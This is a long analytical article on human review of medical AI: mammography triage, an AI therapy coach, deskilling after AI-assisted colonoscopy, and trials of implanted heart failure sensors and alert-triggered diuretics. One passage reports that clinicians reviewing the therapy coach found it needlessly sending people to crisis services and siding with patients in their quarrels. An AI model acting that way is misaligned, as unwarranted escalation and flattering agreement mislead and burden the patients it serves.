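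The rarity of cancer is also a reason to send radiologists the suspicious cases. In Córdoba, the AI routine found one cancer for every 50 mammograms that radiologists read, compared with one for every 158 under ordinary double reading. Wolfe doubts that removing a smaller share of mammograms would make much difference. If software removed half of a North American screening list, the share of women on the list who have cancer would rise only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

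### Every case, or a selection

Scult and colleagues argue against having a clinician review every output. Several of them work for Grow Therapy, an American company whose AI coach talks to patients between therapy sessions, so they have an interest in that conclusion. In more than 350,000 conversations, a second language model was used to check for signs of danger, and another automated evaluation scored each one for quality. Clinicians concentrated on safety alerts, low scores and unusually long conversations, and read a random sample of the rest.

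This kind of review found recurring faults. The system unnecessarily sent people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, and the coach sided with patients in their quarrels with others. The company could correct such patterns for everyone. A clinician approving conversations one at a time might have dealt with each instance without noticing the pattern.

A selection gives up protection for the people outside it. The share of mistakes that reviewers correct is roughly

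share of mistakes that reach a reviewer × chance that the reviewer catches them.

If results matched Taib's experiment, clinicians who reviewed every case beside the software would catch 39% of the cancers it missed. If they instead reviewed a random 5% of cases, and were as alert as readers without AI, they would catch 71% of the missed cancers in that sample, or about 3.6% of all those missed (0.05 × 0.71). Such a sample can help to measure how the software performs, but it directly protects very few patients.

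Choosing cases by suspicion could do better. To match full review, the selection would have to contain 55% of the software's mistakes (0.39 / 0.71). That share would be lower if reviewers in a real clinic, where cancers are rare, caught a smaller proportion of mistakes than they did in the experiment. If full review caught only 10%, a selection containing 14% of the mistakes would match it.

It is hard to find a rule that picks out the software's mistakes. The software's own score cannot do it, because the dangerous mistakes are cancers it scored as harmless. The rule needs other information, such as earlier images. In Copenhagen, every cancer that radiologists caught among low-scoring mammograms was new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, so a program that compared the two images might have sent those cases to a radiologist. It would also send many healthy women's mammograms,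 and none of these studies tested such a program.

Another option is for radiologists to look at low-risk mammograms quickly and spend more time on the others. Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, quoted in a second Diagnostic Imaging article, favour this because the cancers their software missed tended to be small and had not reached the lymph nodes. They were considering annual screening, however, and a missed cancer has longer to grow where women are screened every two or three years.

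### Who answers for the decision

A reviewer who catches few mistakes can still give the patient someone who can be questioned and must give reasons. But the review is only a formality unless the reviewer has a view of the case that is independent of the software's output. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites the medical ethics writer Daniel Sokol, who advises that clinicians should be able to give reasons for following or rejecting a recommendation beyond the fact that the software made it, and should record those reasons.

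The record can also improve accuracy later. Pesapane suggests writing one line about every disagreement with the software, so that after a year a department knows where the software fails on its own patients. This would miss cases in which the radiologist and the software made the same mistake.

Dratsch told RSNA that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias, so holding reviewers accountable may also make them more careful. But it does not give them the time or the practice to find one cancer in 1,800 mammograms. If a hospital knows that its reviewers will miss most such errors, naming the reviewers as the safeguard shifts the blame to them without reducing the risk. The hospital and the manufacturer are better placed to answer for error rates because they can see them across thousands of patients, while an individual reviewer cannot.

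### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths, and from then on they used it on some days but not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

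Before AI was introduced, endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After its introduction, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and more than the software changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have spent less time on each examination. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of patients. The centre with the highest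 detection rate beforehand, 39.7%, had the largest fall, some of which could be because chance had raised its rate in the earlier quarter.

The detection rate in examinations with AI supports the idea that the patients had changed. An earlier trial found that the same software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%, but the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with it. Fewer adenomas among the new patients would explain why detection was low both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead favour the explanation that exposure to AI lowered the doctors' performance without it. If so, randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because exposure to it had already lowered the performance of the doctors in the comparison group.

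It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time cannot explain the fall because such experienced doctors' skills would hardly change in a few months. The same reasoning counts against skill loss caused by AI. Doctors used to the software's marks might instead pay less attention on days without them, which would be easier to reverse. The effect on later cancers is also uncertain, because the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

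### Replies and a contrary result

The Comment published with the study called it the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling, according to a media release on Scimex. The researchers were more cautious when they answered letters in the same journal, describing their work as hypothesis-generating and calling for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

In one of those letters, which shares the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use a reliable tool shift their effort to other parts of the job, such as examining the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the tool fails. They want hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule regular work with the software off. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who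 might learn to look for the software's marks and never learn to search systematically themselves.

A larger study from Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. When working without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the result but noted that the team included developers of the software.

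A reply to Okumura and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so a difference that large may instead mean that the patients in the two kinds of room differed despite the matching. That would also weaken the reassurance about doctors' skill.

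Neither study followed doctors who had stopped doing the task. The endoscopists in both countries still examined patients without AI. Radiologists in a programme like Córdoba's would no longer see most normal mammograms, yet ATMON, Vara's monitoring system, relies on them to resume full reading. Budzyń and colleagues propose randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work for periods with and without AI. A trial of autonomous screening would also need a period in which radiologists read only suspicious cases, followed by a test on ordinary ones.

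## Implanted sensors that warn of worsening heart failure

A heart failure sensor produces new measurements every day, and the software has to distinguish the start of a decompensation from ordinary variation. HeartLogic, made by the American company Boston Scientific, does this for patients who already have one of the company's implanted defibrillators. These devices shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, and some also pace it so that its two sides beat together. HeartLogic alerts the clinic, and a clinician decides whether to change the patient's treatment. CardioMEMS, from Abbott, is a separate implant that measures blood pressure in the artery leading to the lungs.

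### From five signals to one number

HeartLogic uses five kinds of measurement. The sampling times below come from *Invasive and Non-Invasive Remote Patient Monitoring Devices for Heart Failure*, and most of the physiology from *Remote Management of Heart Failure in Patients with Implantable Devices*.

| Signal | How the device samples it | Typical change as heart failure worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds | Every 20 minutes | The first sound, linked to contraction, weakens; the third, linked to filling, gets stronger |
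| Chest impedance (resistance to a small electric current) | Every 2 minutes | Falls, because fluid in the lungs conducts better than air |
| Breathing | Median rate and volume of all valid breaths | Becomes fast and shallow |
| Heart rate | Every beat between midnight and morning | Rises |
| Activity | Hours active per day | Falls |

A bedside unit uploads the data. Once a day, a formula that Boston Scientific keeps private turns them into an index between 0 and 100, using the patient's own values over up to three months as the baseline. A personal baseline is useful because a resting pulse of 80 is normal for one patient and a warning sign in another, but a very slow decline could become part of the baseline.

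An alert starts when the index reaches 16 and ends when it falls to 6 or below. Without this gap, an index hovering around 16 could set off a new alert every few days, but the gap also makes alerts long. In *HeartLogic remote monitoring* (2025), a study of 392 patients at one hospital, the median alert lasted 35 days. Software that raised the diuretic dose for the whole alert would therefore often overtreat patients, so any automatic treatment would need its own stopping rule.

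### MultiSENSE and PREEMPT-HF

Boston Scientific sponsored the two main studies of HeartLogic's accuracy. The first, MultiSENSE, followed 900 patients with pacing defibrillators for up to a year. The developers chose from thousands of candidate features, according to Boston Scientific's *About MultiSENSE*. With that many, some will fit the data by chance, so the developers built the algorithm on 500 patients and tested it on the other 400, whose data they had kept separate.

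The test group had 50 heart failure events, meaning hospital admissions or unscheduled visits for intravenous treatment. Boehmer, Hariharan and colleagues report in *A Multisensor Algorithm Predicts Heart Failure Events in Patients With Implanted Devices* that HeartLogic detected 70% of these events (95% confidence interval 55.4% to 82.1%), with a median of 34 days' notice. It produced 1.47 unexplained alerts per patient-year. Both results easily met the study's targets, but the targets were lenient, requiring HeartLogic to detect more than 40% of events and produce fewer than two unexplained alerts per patient-year.

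PREEMPT-HF was much larger, with 2,155 patients at 103 sites followed for 12 months. Sauer, Stolen and colleagues (2025) found a sensitivity of 78.3% and 1.18 false alerts per patient-year in *Results of the Precision Event Monitoring for Patients With Heart Failure*. Alerts gave a median of 35 days' notice, according to Boston Scientific's *Results of the PREcision Event Monitoring for PatienTs with Heart Failure*. The company compares the false alert rate with 1.56 in MultiSENSE. The published MultiSENSE rate is 1.47, presumably lower because it counts only "unexplained" alerts, which leaves out those with some other known cause.

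Patients and clinicians in PREEMPT-HF could not see the index or the alerts. Clinicians therefore could not respond to an alert with treatment that prevented the predicted event, which would have made a correct warning look like a false alarm. They also could not admit patients more readily because of an alert, which would have made HeartLogic look better. This blinding is especially important because the manufacturer paid for the study. But because nobody acted on the alerts, PREEMPT-HF can't show whether acting on them helps.

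Boston Scientific also cites 67–74% fewer heart failure hospitalisations with HeartLogic, based on observational before-and-after comparisons. These probably overstate the benefit, because patients who start monitoring after a bad spell would often have improved without it.

### How many alerts are real?

Suppose 100 patients with HeartLogic have 20 heart failure events between them in a year. At PREEMPT-HF's sensitivity, HeartLogic would warn of about 16 of those events. The same patients would also have 118 false alerts, so about one alert in eight would correctly warn of an event.

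The assumed twenty events is too high for the patients in PREEMPT-HF. Sauer and colleagues counted 243 hospitalisations for heart failure, or about 11 per 100 patients a year. HeartLogic would warn of about nine of these, and roughly one alert in 14 would be followed by a hospitalisation. Counting outpatient visits as well would improve the ratio a little.

Boston Scientific's figures give a more direct estimate. There were 1.25 alerts per patient-year, of which 1.18 were false. That leaves seven true alerts per 100 patients a year, or one in every 18 alerts. This estimate may be lower partly because a single long alert can cover two admissions, and more than a third of the hospitalisations in PREEMPT-HF were not the patient's index admission.

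| Basis, for 100 patients over a year | True warnings | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 events (assumed) | 16 | 118 | 1 in 8 |
| 11 hospitalisations (PREEMPT-HF) | 9 | 118 | 1 in 14 |
| Alert totals from Boston Scientific | 7 | 118 | 1 in 18 |

For the first two rows, with e for events per patient-year, s for sensitivity and f for false alerts per patient-year,

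share of alerts that are real = s × e / (s × e + f).

If a sensor detects 78.3% of heart failure events and gives 1.18 false alerts per patient per year, patients would need to average 1.5 events a year for half of the alerts to be real. As in cancer screening, most alerts are false because the event is rare.

This ratio is tolerable for an advisory system. A clinic with 100 patients gets two or three alerts a week, and a nurse can phone each patient. If every alert triggered a course of extra diuretic without review, the same 100 patients would get about 125 courses a year, nearly all of them when no event was coming. If treatment prevented half of the nine events that came with a warning, the policy would do more harm than good once more than about 4% of the 118 unnecessary courses caused something as serious as a hospital admission, such as a fall from low blood pressure or a kidney injury.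 The American College of Cardiology's *ALLEVIATE-HF* (2026) reports that, in a trial, tying alerts from another implanted monitor to preset diuretic doses was safe but did not reduce cardiovascular events.

This calculation, however, counts every alert not followed by an admission or a visit as false, and some of those patients had excess fluid that cleared up without either. Clinicians who check on patients after an alert find a problem far more often. In *Performance of a HeartLogic Based Care Path*, 71% of alerts coincided with fluid retention. In *Prospective evaluation of the multisensor HeartLogic algorithm for heart failure monitoring*, clinicians judged 60 of 100 alerts clinically meaningful, and in 48 of those 60 they had not known about the problem. These figures are probably too high, because the clinicians knew about the alert and were looking for something to explain it.

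### What clinicians do with the alerts

The best evidence on the value of human review comes from *Impact and safety of remote monitoring of heart failure patients* (Gandjbakhch, Jacon and colleagues, 2025), a study of 309 patients in France that had no control group. When a patient's index reached 16, the clinic contacted the patient and decided whether to adjust treatment. There were 406 alerts in a year, and clinicians changed treatment after 39.6% of them.

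Sixteen unplanned hospitalisations for heart failure followed an alert. In 14 of these cases, clinicians had already changed the patient's drugs. Only two followed the roughly 245 alerts after which they made no drug change. The clinicians seem to have identified the patients at real risk. Treating every alert would have meant about 245 more drug changes to prevent at most two admissions. The phone call itself may also have helped, if it led patients to eat less salt or take tablets they had been skipping.

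The 14 hospitalisations also show that a warning and a drug change often aren't enough to prevent admission. Another eight of the 24 admissions came without an alert, so a clinic can't treat the absence of an alert as proof that the patient is well.

Side effects were rare. Gandjbakhch and colleagues report a marked rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney strain, and low blood pressure with symptoms in two patients, and no cases of high potassium. These results are reassuring about diuretic changes that a clinician has selected, but they can't be applied to a system that treats all alerts.

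Workload is a better reason than speed for leaving the clinician out. *HeartLogic remote monitoring* describes the clinics that handle the alerts as understaffed. Speed is a weak reason because a nurse who takes a day to respond would still be in time for most patients. In the one-hospital study of 392 patients, where clinicians could see the alerts, the median time from alert to admission was 15 days. That is less than half the notice in PREEMPT-HF, and a quarter of these admissions came within three days.

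### Measuring the pressure directly

CardioMEMS measures something closer to the cause of the trouble. As heart failure worsens, pressure in the pulmonary artery, which carries blood from the heart to the lungs, tends to rise days or weeks before the patient feels breathless. A doctor places the sensor, 15 millimetres long, in a branch of that artery through a catheter. Each day the patient lies on a special pillow that reads the sensor. The system sends the reading to the clinic, and the health care provider makes any changes to treatment, as the FDA's *CardioMEMS HF System* explains. (The FDA is the US regulator of drugs and medical devices.)

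A European consensus statement by Bayes-Genis, Pagnesi and colleagues (2025), *Remote pulmonary artery pressure-guided management of patients with heart failure*, sets out how clinicians should respond to the readings. They aim to keep the diastolic pressure, the lowest pressure between beats, between 8 and 20 mmHg. They should act if it changes by 3–5 mmHg over two or three days, or by 5 mmHg or more in one day. If fluid has also built up, one option is to double the diuretic for three days. If the pressure stays low, the clinician reduces or stops the diuretic.

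CardioMEMS can detect overtreatment, an important advantage over HeartLogic, which warns only of worsening. In CHAMPION, the first large trial of CardioMEMS, clinicians who saw the readings both raised and lowered diuretic doses more often than those who did not.

Responding to the sensor readings takes a good deal of work. In a later trial, GUIDE-HF, clinicians with access to the readings made 1.03 drug changes per patient per month, compared with 0.61 in the control group. For 100 patients, that is about 1,240 changes a year instead of 730. Nurses do much of this work, and cardiologists help with difficult cases.

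### The trials of CardioMEMS

Three randomised trials have compared care guided by CardioMEMS with ordinary care. The CHAMPION counts come from *Recent Advances in Remote Pulmonary Artery Pressure Monitoring*, the MONITOR-HF counts from a Portuguese-language review, *Estratégias Percutâneas em Doenças Estruturais*, and the GUIDE-HF counts from the trial's 2021 report in The Lancet. Numbers in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

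| | CHAMPION | GUIDE-HF | MONITOR-HF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 550 | 1,000 | 348 |
| Control group | Sensor, with readings hidden from clinicians | Sensor, with readings hidden from clinicians | No sensor |
| What the figures count | Heart failure hospitalisations over 15 months | Deaths and heart failure events over 12 months | Heart failure hospitalisations over about 1.8 years |
| Guided care against control | 158 against 254 | 253 against 289 | 117 against 212 |
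| Ratio | 0.63 (0.52–0.77) | 0.88 (0.74–1.05) | 0.56 (0.38–0.84) |

GUIDE-HF, the largest trial, did not show a benefit on its main outcome. It included patients with milder disease, many of whom already had pressures in the target range, and the COVID-19 pandemic began while it was running. A planned sensitivity analysis of the period before the pandemic did find a benefit. The pandemic is therefore a plausible explanation for the neutral result, but this analysis is weaker evidence of benefit than a positive trial would have been.

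MONITOR-HF had the largest effect but the weakest protection against bias. Everyone knew who had a sensor, which can influence how patients rate their quality of life and when doctors admit them. Average pressure fell from 33.3 to 24.9 mmHg in patients with sensors, but the trial did not track pressure in the control group. According to the Portuguese-language review, the fall makes a placebo effect less likely. In GUIDE-HF, where both groups had sensors, pressure also fell in the control group, and the drop with guided care was less than 2 mmHg larger.

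Together the trials are good evidence that the readings keep patients out of hospital. A meta-analysis of all three, with 1,898 patients, found 30% fewer heart failure hospitalisations but no reduction in deaths, and none of the trials found a reduction in deaths on its own. A second meta-analysis found fewer deaths (ratio 0.75, 0.57–0.99) among 1,350 patients whose hearts pumped weakly, but it left out MONITOR-HF and included a trial, of a different sensor, that had stopped early because of complications. The effect on survival remains uncertain because the interval ends so close to 1.

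In August 2026, the European Society of Cardiology strengthened its advice on pressure monitoring for patients who get symptoms on light activity, from "may consider" to "should consider", according to Hodson (2026) in *Abbott Technologies Included in Updated ESC Heart Failure Guidelines*. PASSPORT-HF, a German randomised trial that includes hard endpoints, has stopped recruiting, as DataLookout's *Pulmonary Artery Sensor System Pressure Monitoring to Improve Heart Failure (HF) Outcomes* shows.

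These results depended on both the sensor and the clinicians. In October 2026 Abbott announced FDA approval for the Dynamic Treatment Plan, a feature that lets a clinician set up a plan for adjusting a patient's drugs according to pressure. The software can then send dose instructions straight to the patient's phone. *FDA Approves New Capabilities for Abbott's CardioMEMS HF System* (Hodson, 2026) reports that Abbott planned to release the feature before the end of the year. The clinician approves the rule in advance instead of each dose, which moves CardioMEMS from advisory use towards monitored autonomy. None of the three trials tested this kind of care. PROACTIVE-HF-2, a randomised trial of a rival sensor called Cordella, is studying a strategy in which patients manage their own treatment under a clinician's direction.

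### When the readings are wrong

Missing data are the most common problem. In three studies of CardioMEMS that Bayes-Genis and colleagues summarise, patients sent readings on 76% to 86% of days. A reading may be missing because the patient is on holiday, the connection is faulty or the patient is too ill to take it, so software should not assume that the last value still holds. HeartLogic depends less on the patient because the implant takes measurements automatically, but the data still have to reach the clinic through the bedside unit.

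Some patients lose their readings altogether. *Utilizing a substitute pulmonary artery pressure sensor system* (Griffiths, Segers and colleagues, 2026) describes a 70-year-old woman whose CardioMEMS sensor faced sideways, which weakened its signal. Arthritis and a narrowed spine also made it increasingly hard for her to lie flat. Her doctors eventually implanted a Cordella sensor, which works while the patient is sitting.

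One patient had both a CardioMEMS and a Cordella sensor, so her doctors could compare them. When she was lying down, her mean pressure was 13 mmHg by CardioMEMS and 12 by Cordella, but her diastolic pressure was 10 by CardioMEMS and 5 by Cordella. Clinicians base treatment on the diastolic pressure, which has a consensus target range of 8 to 20. The CardioMEMS reading was within that range, while the Cordella reading was below it, a sign that she might need less diuretic. This is a single comparison, with sensors in different arteries, but it shows how a small disagreement can change the treatment chosen under a fixed rule.

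A sensor's readings can also drift from the true pressure. *Wedged Sensor in Distress?* describes a sensor that had moved within six months and gave a dampened signal until doctors recalibrated it. Recalibration appears to be rare. *Remote monitoring of chronic heart failure patients* counts 35 cases in more than 5,500 implants, or about 0.6%, but this includes only errors that somebody noticed, and confirming one requires another heart catheter procedure. *Use of the CardioMEMS Device in Children* cites reports of average differences of 4–6 mmHg after two months, as large as the change that calls for treatment.

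Even an accurate measurement can mislead if another illness resembles fluid overload. Pneumonia makes a patient breathe faster, raises the pulse and keeps the patient in bed, so it can shift several of HeartLogic's five inputs in the same direction as heart failure, and combining them is little help. A feverish patient who is eating and drinking less could become dangerously dehydrated on extra diuretic. With CardioMEMS, Bayes-Genis and colleagues advise clinicians to look for causes such as sleep apnoea, anaemia, a new valve problem or an irregular heartbeat if the pressure stays high. They recommend raising the diuretic only when fluid has increased along with pressure. Disease of the lung's own blood vessels can keep the pressure high without excess fluid, and such patients need a different target.

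Faults in a sensor's supporting software can affect many patients at once. On 30 September 2024, Abbott moved its CardioMEMS data to a cloud service, and 3.9% of the home units reverted to an outdated configuration file. The units use this file to convert the raw signal into a pressure, so some patients' readings may have been wrong from then on. Abbott's *Urgent* (2024), a letter to doctors, says the company learned of the problem from complaints. Abbott started correcting the files on 15 October, but the correction failed on some units, which it had to replace.

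Abbott told clinicians not to use the affected readings for treatment. A clinician who saw a patient's pressure jump overnight could phone to ask about symptoms or request a second measurement. The Dynamic Treatment Plan did not exist yet. If it had been running, it could have sent patients new doses based on the faulty readings before anyone complained, unless it could recognise an implausible jump.

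## A trial that tied sensor alerts to preset diuretic doses

An alert about worsening heart failure helps a patient only if someone responds with a treatment that works. ALLEVIATE-HF, a randomised trial in the United States, tested the two together. When software rated a patient as high risk, a nurse could start a four-day course of extra diuretic that the patient's doctor had prescribed in advance. In *Risk-Based Nurse-Managed Personalized Heart Failure Interventions*, Butler, Kahwash and colleagues (2026) report that the courses were safe but that patients did no better than with ordinary care. Fewer than a third of first alerts led to treatment within two weeks, so it is hard to tell why patients did not benefit.

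### From the alert to the extra dose

The monitor, Medtronic's Reveal LINQ, sits under the skin of the chest, and doctors mostly use it to record heart rhythm. Patients don't need a defibrillator, as they do for HeartLogic, or a sensor in an artery, as they do for CardioMEMS. Kahwash, Zile and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Intervention Strategy Based on a Risk Score*, describe how the process worked in the trial's first phase:

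1. The monitor records the heart's electrical activity, the patient's movement and the electrical resistance of the surrounding tissue, which falls as fluid builds up. These give daily values for fluid, breathing rate, heart rate and its variability, activity, and atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that starts in the heart's upper chambers). Software combines several days of values into a risk score.
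2. If the score crosses the high-risk threshold, the software alerts a central team of heart failure nurses. Medtronic, which funded the trial, also ran this nursing service.
3. A nurse checks for reasons not to treat.
4. If there are none, the nurse starts the four-day course, even if the patient feels well. The study doctor chose the drug and dose for that patient at enrolment, for example double the usual diuretic. The doctor also set the fall in weight or blood pressure at which the patient must stop.
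5. If the score is still high 14 days after the course ends, the nurse goes through the same steps again. After three courses in 90 days, the nurse starts no more until the doctor has brought the risk down in some other way.

This was close to case-by-case approval, since no dose changed until a nurse had looked at the case. But the nurses had limited discretion, because the protocol specified what to do in most situations.

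| Reason not to treat at once | What the protocol required |
|---|---|
| Fever, low blood pressure, a recent hospital stay or another passing condition | Wait 7 days, then reassess |
| Recent change to heart failure drugs | Wait 14 days, then reassess |
| Patient has not been taking the usual diuretic but has no worse symptoms | Encourage the patient to take it and reassess after 7 days |
| Problem with the monitor, such as rotation under the skin | Wait 30 days |
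| New atrial fibrillation, or a pulse above the patient's safety limit during it | Wait for the study doctor's approval |
| End-stage kidney disease or another lasting reason | Ask the trial's steering committee to exclude the patient from further courses |

### The first 59 patients

The investigators made major changes to the protocol after enrolment had begun, so they reported the first 59 patients separately. Thirty-three of these patients had a total of 146 high-risk alerts. Nurses treated patients in response to 75 of these alerts, after a delay in 27 cases. Some alerts led to repeat courses of diuretics, which brought the total to 118 courses.

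None of the 118 courses caused a serious adverse event, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on the true rate is about 2.5%. But only 25 patients received these courses, and if the risk depends mainly on the patient, the bound is about 11%.

Where follow-up information was available, symptoms cleared up after 37 of the 46 courses that began with worse symptoms. The risk score fell within 60 days for 64 of the 75 treated alerts. Kahwash and colleagues took the fall in scores as evidence of cause and effect, but they did not compare it with scores after similar untreated alerts, and both symptoms and scores can improve on their own.

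Patients lost an average of only 1.5 pounds (0.7 kg) during a course. The nursing protocol by Gori and colleagues sets a target of about that much weight loss in a single day when fluid has built up. Either the extra doses were too weak or many patients had little fluid to lose.

In the first phase, 17 heart failure events occurred in patients who had been at high risk at some point in the previous 30 days. In 13 of the 17, the patient had received no course of extra diuretic in the 60 days before the event.

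### How the main trial worked

The main trial included 711 patients at 52 US sites and ran until June 2025. Their average age was 71, and 68% had heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood but fills poorly. All had symptoms and either recent treatment for worsening heart failure or a raised blood marker of it. Every patient received the monitor. The investigators randomised 357 to the alert and treatment process and 354 to ordinary care with their sensor data hidden. After 13 months, the control patients moved to the alert process.

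The American College of Cardiology describes the trial as double-blind, but according to Syfrah (2020), a copy of the trial's registry entry, blinding ended for an intervention patient when someone contacted the patient or the study doctor about a high-risk score. The main analysis counted only patients with at least one such score, about 207 in the intervention group and 219 in the control group. Many of those 207 would therefore have learned which group they were in. Knowing this could have made them rate their own health more favourably, so it is unlikely to explain the lack of benefit. Leaving out patients who never had a high-risk score was fair, because the first such score comes before any treatment it could trigger.

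The main outcome was a *win ratio*. To calculate it, the investigators compare every intervention patient with every control patient, about 45,000 pairs in total, and determine who did better in each pair. They start with the most serious outcome, cardiovascular death, and move to the next outcome only if the two patients tie. The remaining outcomes, in order, are hospitalisation for heart failure, outpatient heart failure events, a questionnaire about symptoms and daily life, and the distance the patient can walk in six minutes.

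Win ratio = pairs in which the intervention patient did better / pairs in which the control patient did better

The ratio excludes tied pairs. A ratio of 1 means neither group did better, and 0.79 means intervention patients won 79 pairs for every 100 they lost. The method lets investigators combine deaths with how patients feel, but a pair decided by walking distance counts as much as one decided by a death.

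### What the main trial found

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Win ratio | 0.79 | 0.62–1.01 |
| Win ratio, adjusted for questionnaire scores at the start | 1.02 | 0.80–1.31 |
| Hazard ratio for cardiovascular deaths and heart failure events | 1.43 | 0.95–2.15 |
| Serious adverse events related to the extra medication | 3 in 931 courses (0.32%) | 0.10–0.99% |

The unadjusted win ratio comes close to showing that the intervention group did worse (p = 0.06), but intervention patients started with a higher average questionnaire score, 66.2 out of 100 compared with 63.1 for control patients, where higher scores mean better health. According to the registry entry, the trial compares *changes* in the score, and patients who start higher have less room to improve. Adjusting for the imbalance in starting scores moved the ratio to 1.02, almost exactly no difference. Questionnaire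 scores must have decided many of the pairs for such a small imbalance to matter so much. The adjusted analysis was exploratory, but it is probably the fairer comparison, and it still shows no benefit.

The hazard ratio compares the rate of events in the two groups, and the rate was 43% higher with the intervention. Sensible Medicine's *Good Ideas Need to Pass Muster in the RCT* reports 133 events in the intervention group and 93 in the control group. The questionnaire imbalance does not explain this, since patients who start out healthier should have fewer events. A difference in past heart attacks might contribute, since 24% of intervention patients had had one, compared with 16% of control patients.

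Chance could also explain the excess, because the confidence interval runs from 5% fewer events to more than twice as many. The interval is this wide probably because some patients had several events each. If every event were independent, the interval would be much narrower, and a gap of 40 would be hard to attribute to chance.

An earlier trial, DOT-HF, also recorded more events when clinicians acted on alerts. *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring* reviews this trial, in which acting on fluid alerts was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.52 (0.97–2.37) and significantly more hospitalisations. Alerts may lead to admissions that would not otherwise have happened, because a doctor who is told that a patient is at high risk has a reason to be careful.

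The safety result is more clearly good. Three serious events occurred in 931 courses, far fewer than the 46 allowed by the investigators' lenient limit of 5%. The rate is also far below the 4% at which, in the earlier example, treating every HeartLogic alert would do more harm than good. But a nurse had checked for fever, low blood pressure and other dangers before each course began, so the result doesn't show how safe the courses would be without that check.

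### Few alerts led to prompt treatment

Only 31% of first high-risk alerts led to treatment within 14 days. Of the patients who had an alert, 64% received the treatment within six months. About 207 intervention patients had an alert, so about 64 were treated within two weeks and about 75 had still not received the treatment after six months.

In the intervention group, 80 cardiovascular deaths or heart failure events followed a high-risk alert. In 83% of these cases (about 66), the patient had not been treated within 14 days. According to the American College of Cardiology, the most common reasons were a recent change to the patient's heart failure drugs and other medical conditions that made the patient's state harder to judge.

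The first reason almost guarantees the 14-day figure. The first-phase protocol required nurses to wait 14 days after a drug change before reassessing the patient. If the main trial kept that rule, a patient whose doctor had just adjusted a drug had little or no chance of treatment within 14 days, however quickly the nurse responded. Some of these patients were also not "untreated" in the ordinary sense, because their doctor had already adjusted a drug.

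### Why the alerts did not help

Butler and colleagues suggest that the approach may have been "overly conservative", meaning that the checks blocked treatment that would have worked. An older trial, OptiLink-HF, lends this some support. It enrolled 1,002 patients whose defibrillators sent fluid alerts. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* explains that doctors had to respond within two working days but could decide to do nothing. The trial found no significant benefit overall, but Calvanese, D'Amore and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care*, cite a later analysis in which patients whose clinics contacted them appropriately after an alert had fewer cardiovascular deaths or heart failure hospitalisations (hazard ratio 0.61, 0.39–0.95). However, patients were not randomised to receive an appropriate response. Clinics that respond well may also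 give better care in other ways, and patients who answer the phone may be more likely to take their tablets.

The ALLEVIATE-HF figures seem to suggest the same thing. About 69% of first alerts went without prompt treatment, but 83% of the events came after untreated alerts. Taken at face value, an event was about twice as likely after an untreated alert as after a treated one. The comparison is rough, since one figure covers first alerts and the other covers events. It is also biased, because the protocol withheld treatment from patients with fevers, low blood pressure or recent hospital stays, who were more likely to end up in hospital anyway. In the French HeartLogic study, most hospitalisations instead followed alerts that clinicians had treated. Neither result is strong evidence of whether the drugs worked.

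Low treatment rates made the trial a weak test of prompt diuretics. If a prompt course prevents 30% of the events that follow an alert, but only 31% of alerts lead to one, the strategy prevents about 9% of those events. The reduction across all events would be smaller, because some occur without an alert. If the count of 133 events covers the same period as the 80 that followed an alert, about 53 occurred without one, and the overall reduction would be about 6%, far too small for a trial of this size to detect. Missed treatment can therefore explain the lack of a visible benefit, but not the higher number of events in the intervention group.

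Alternatively, the alerts may have been poor guides to who needed a diuretic. In the studies that developed the score, a patient counted as high risk at an estimated 7.5% chance of a heart failure event in the next 30 days. Most patients just above that threshold would have no event that month, even without treatment. Sarkar, Koehler and Vasudevan (2024), in *Ambulatory Risk Stratification for Worsening Heart Failure*, examined several of the monitor's signals separately in 1,020 patients. Depending on the signal, a heart failure event followed within 30 days in only 2.5% to 3.1% of the months rated as high risk. The full score should do better in ALLEVIATE-HF because it combines the signals and adds fluid and breathing rate, and because the trial's patients were already at higher risk. But Sarkar and colleagues, who all work for Medtronic, also found that the signals separated high from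 low risk less well in patients with preserved ejection fraction, who made up two-thirds of ALLEVIATE-HF.

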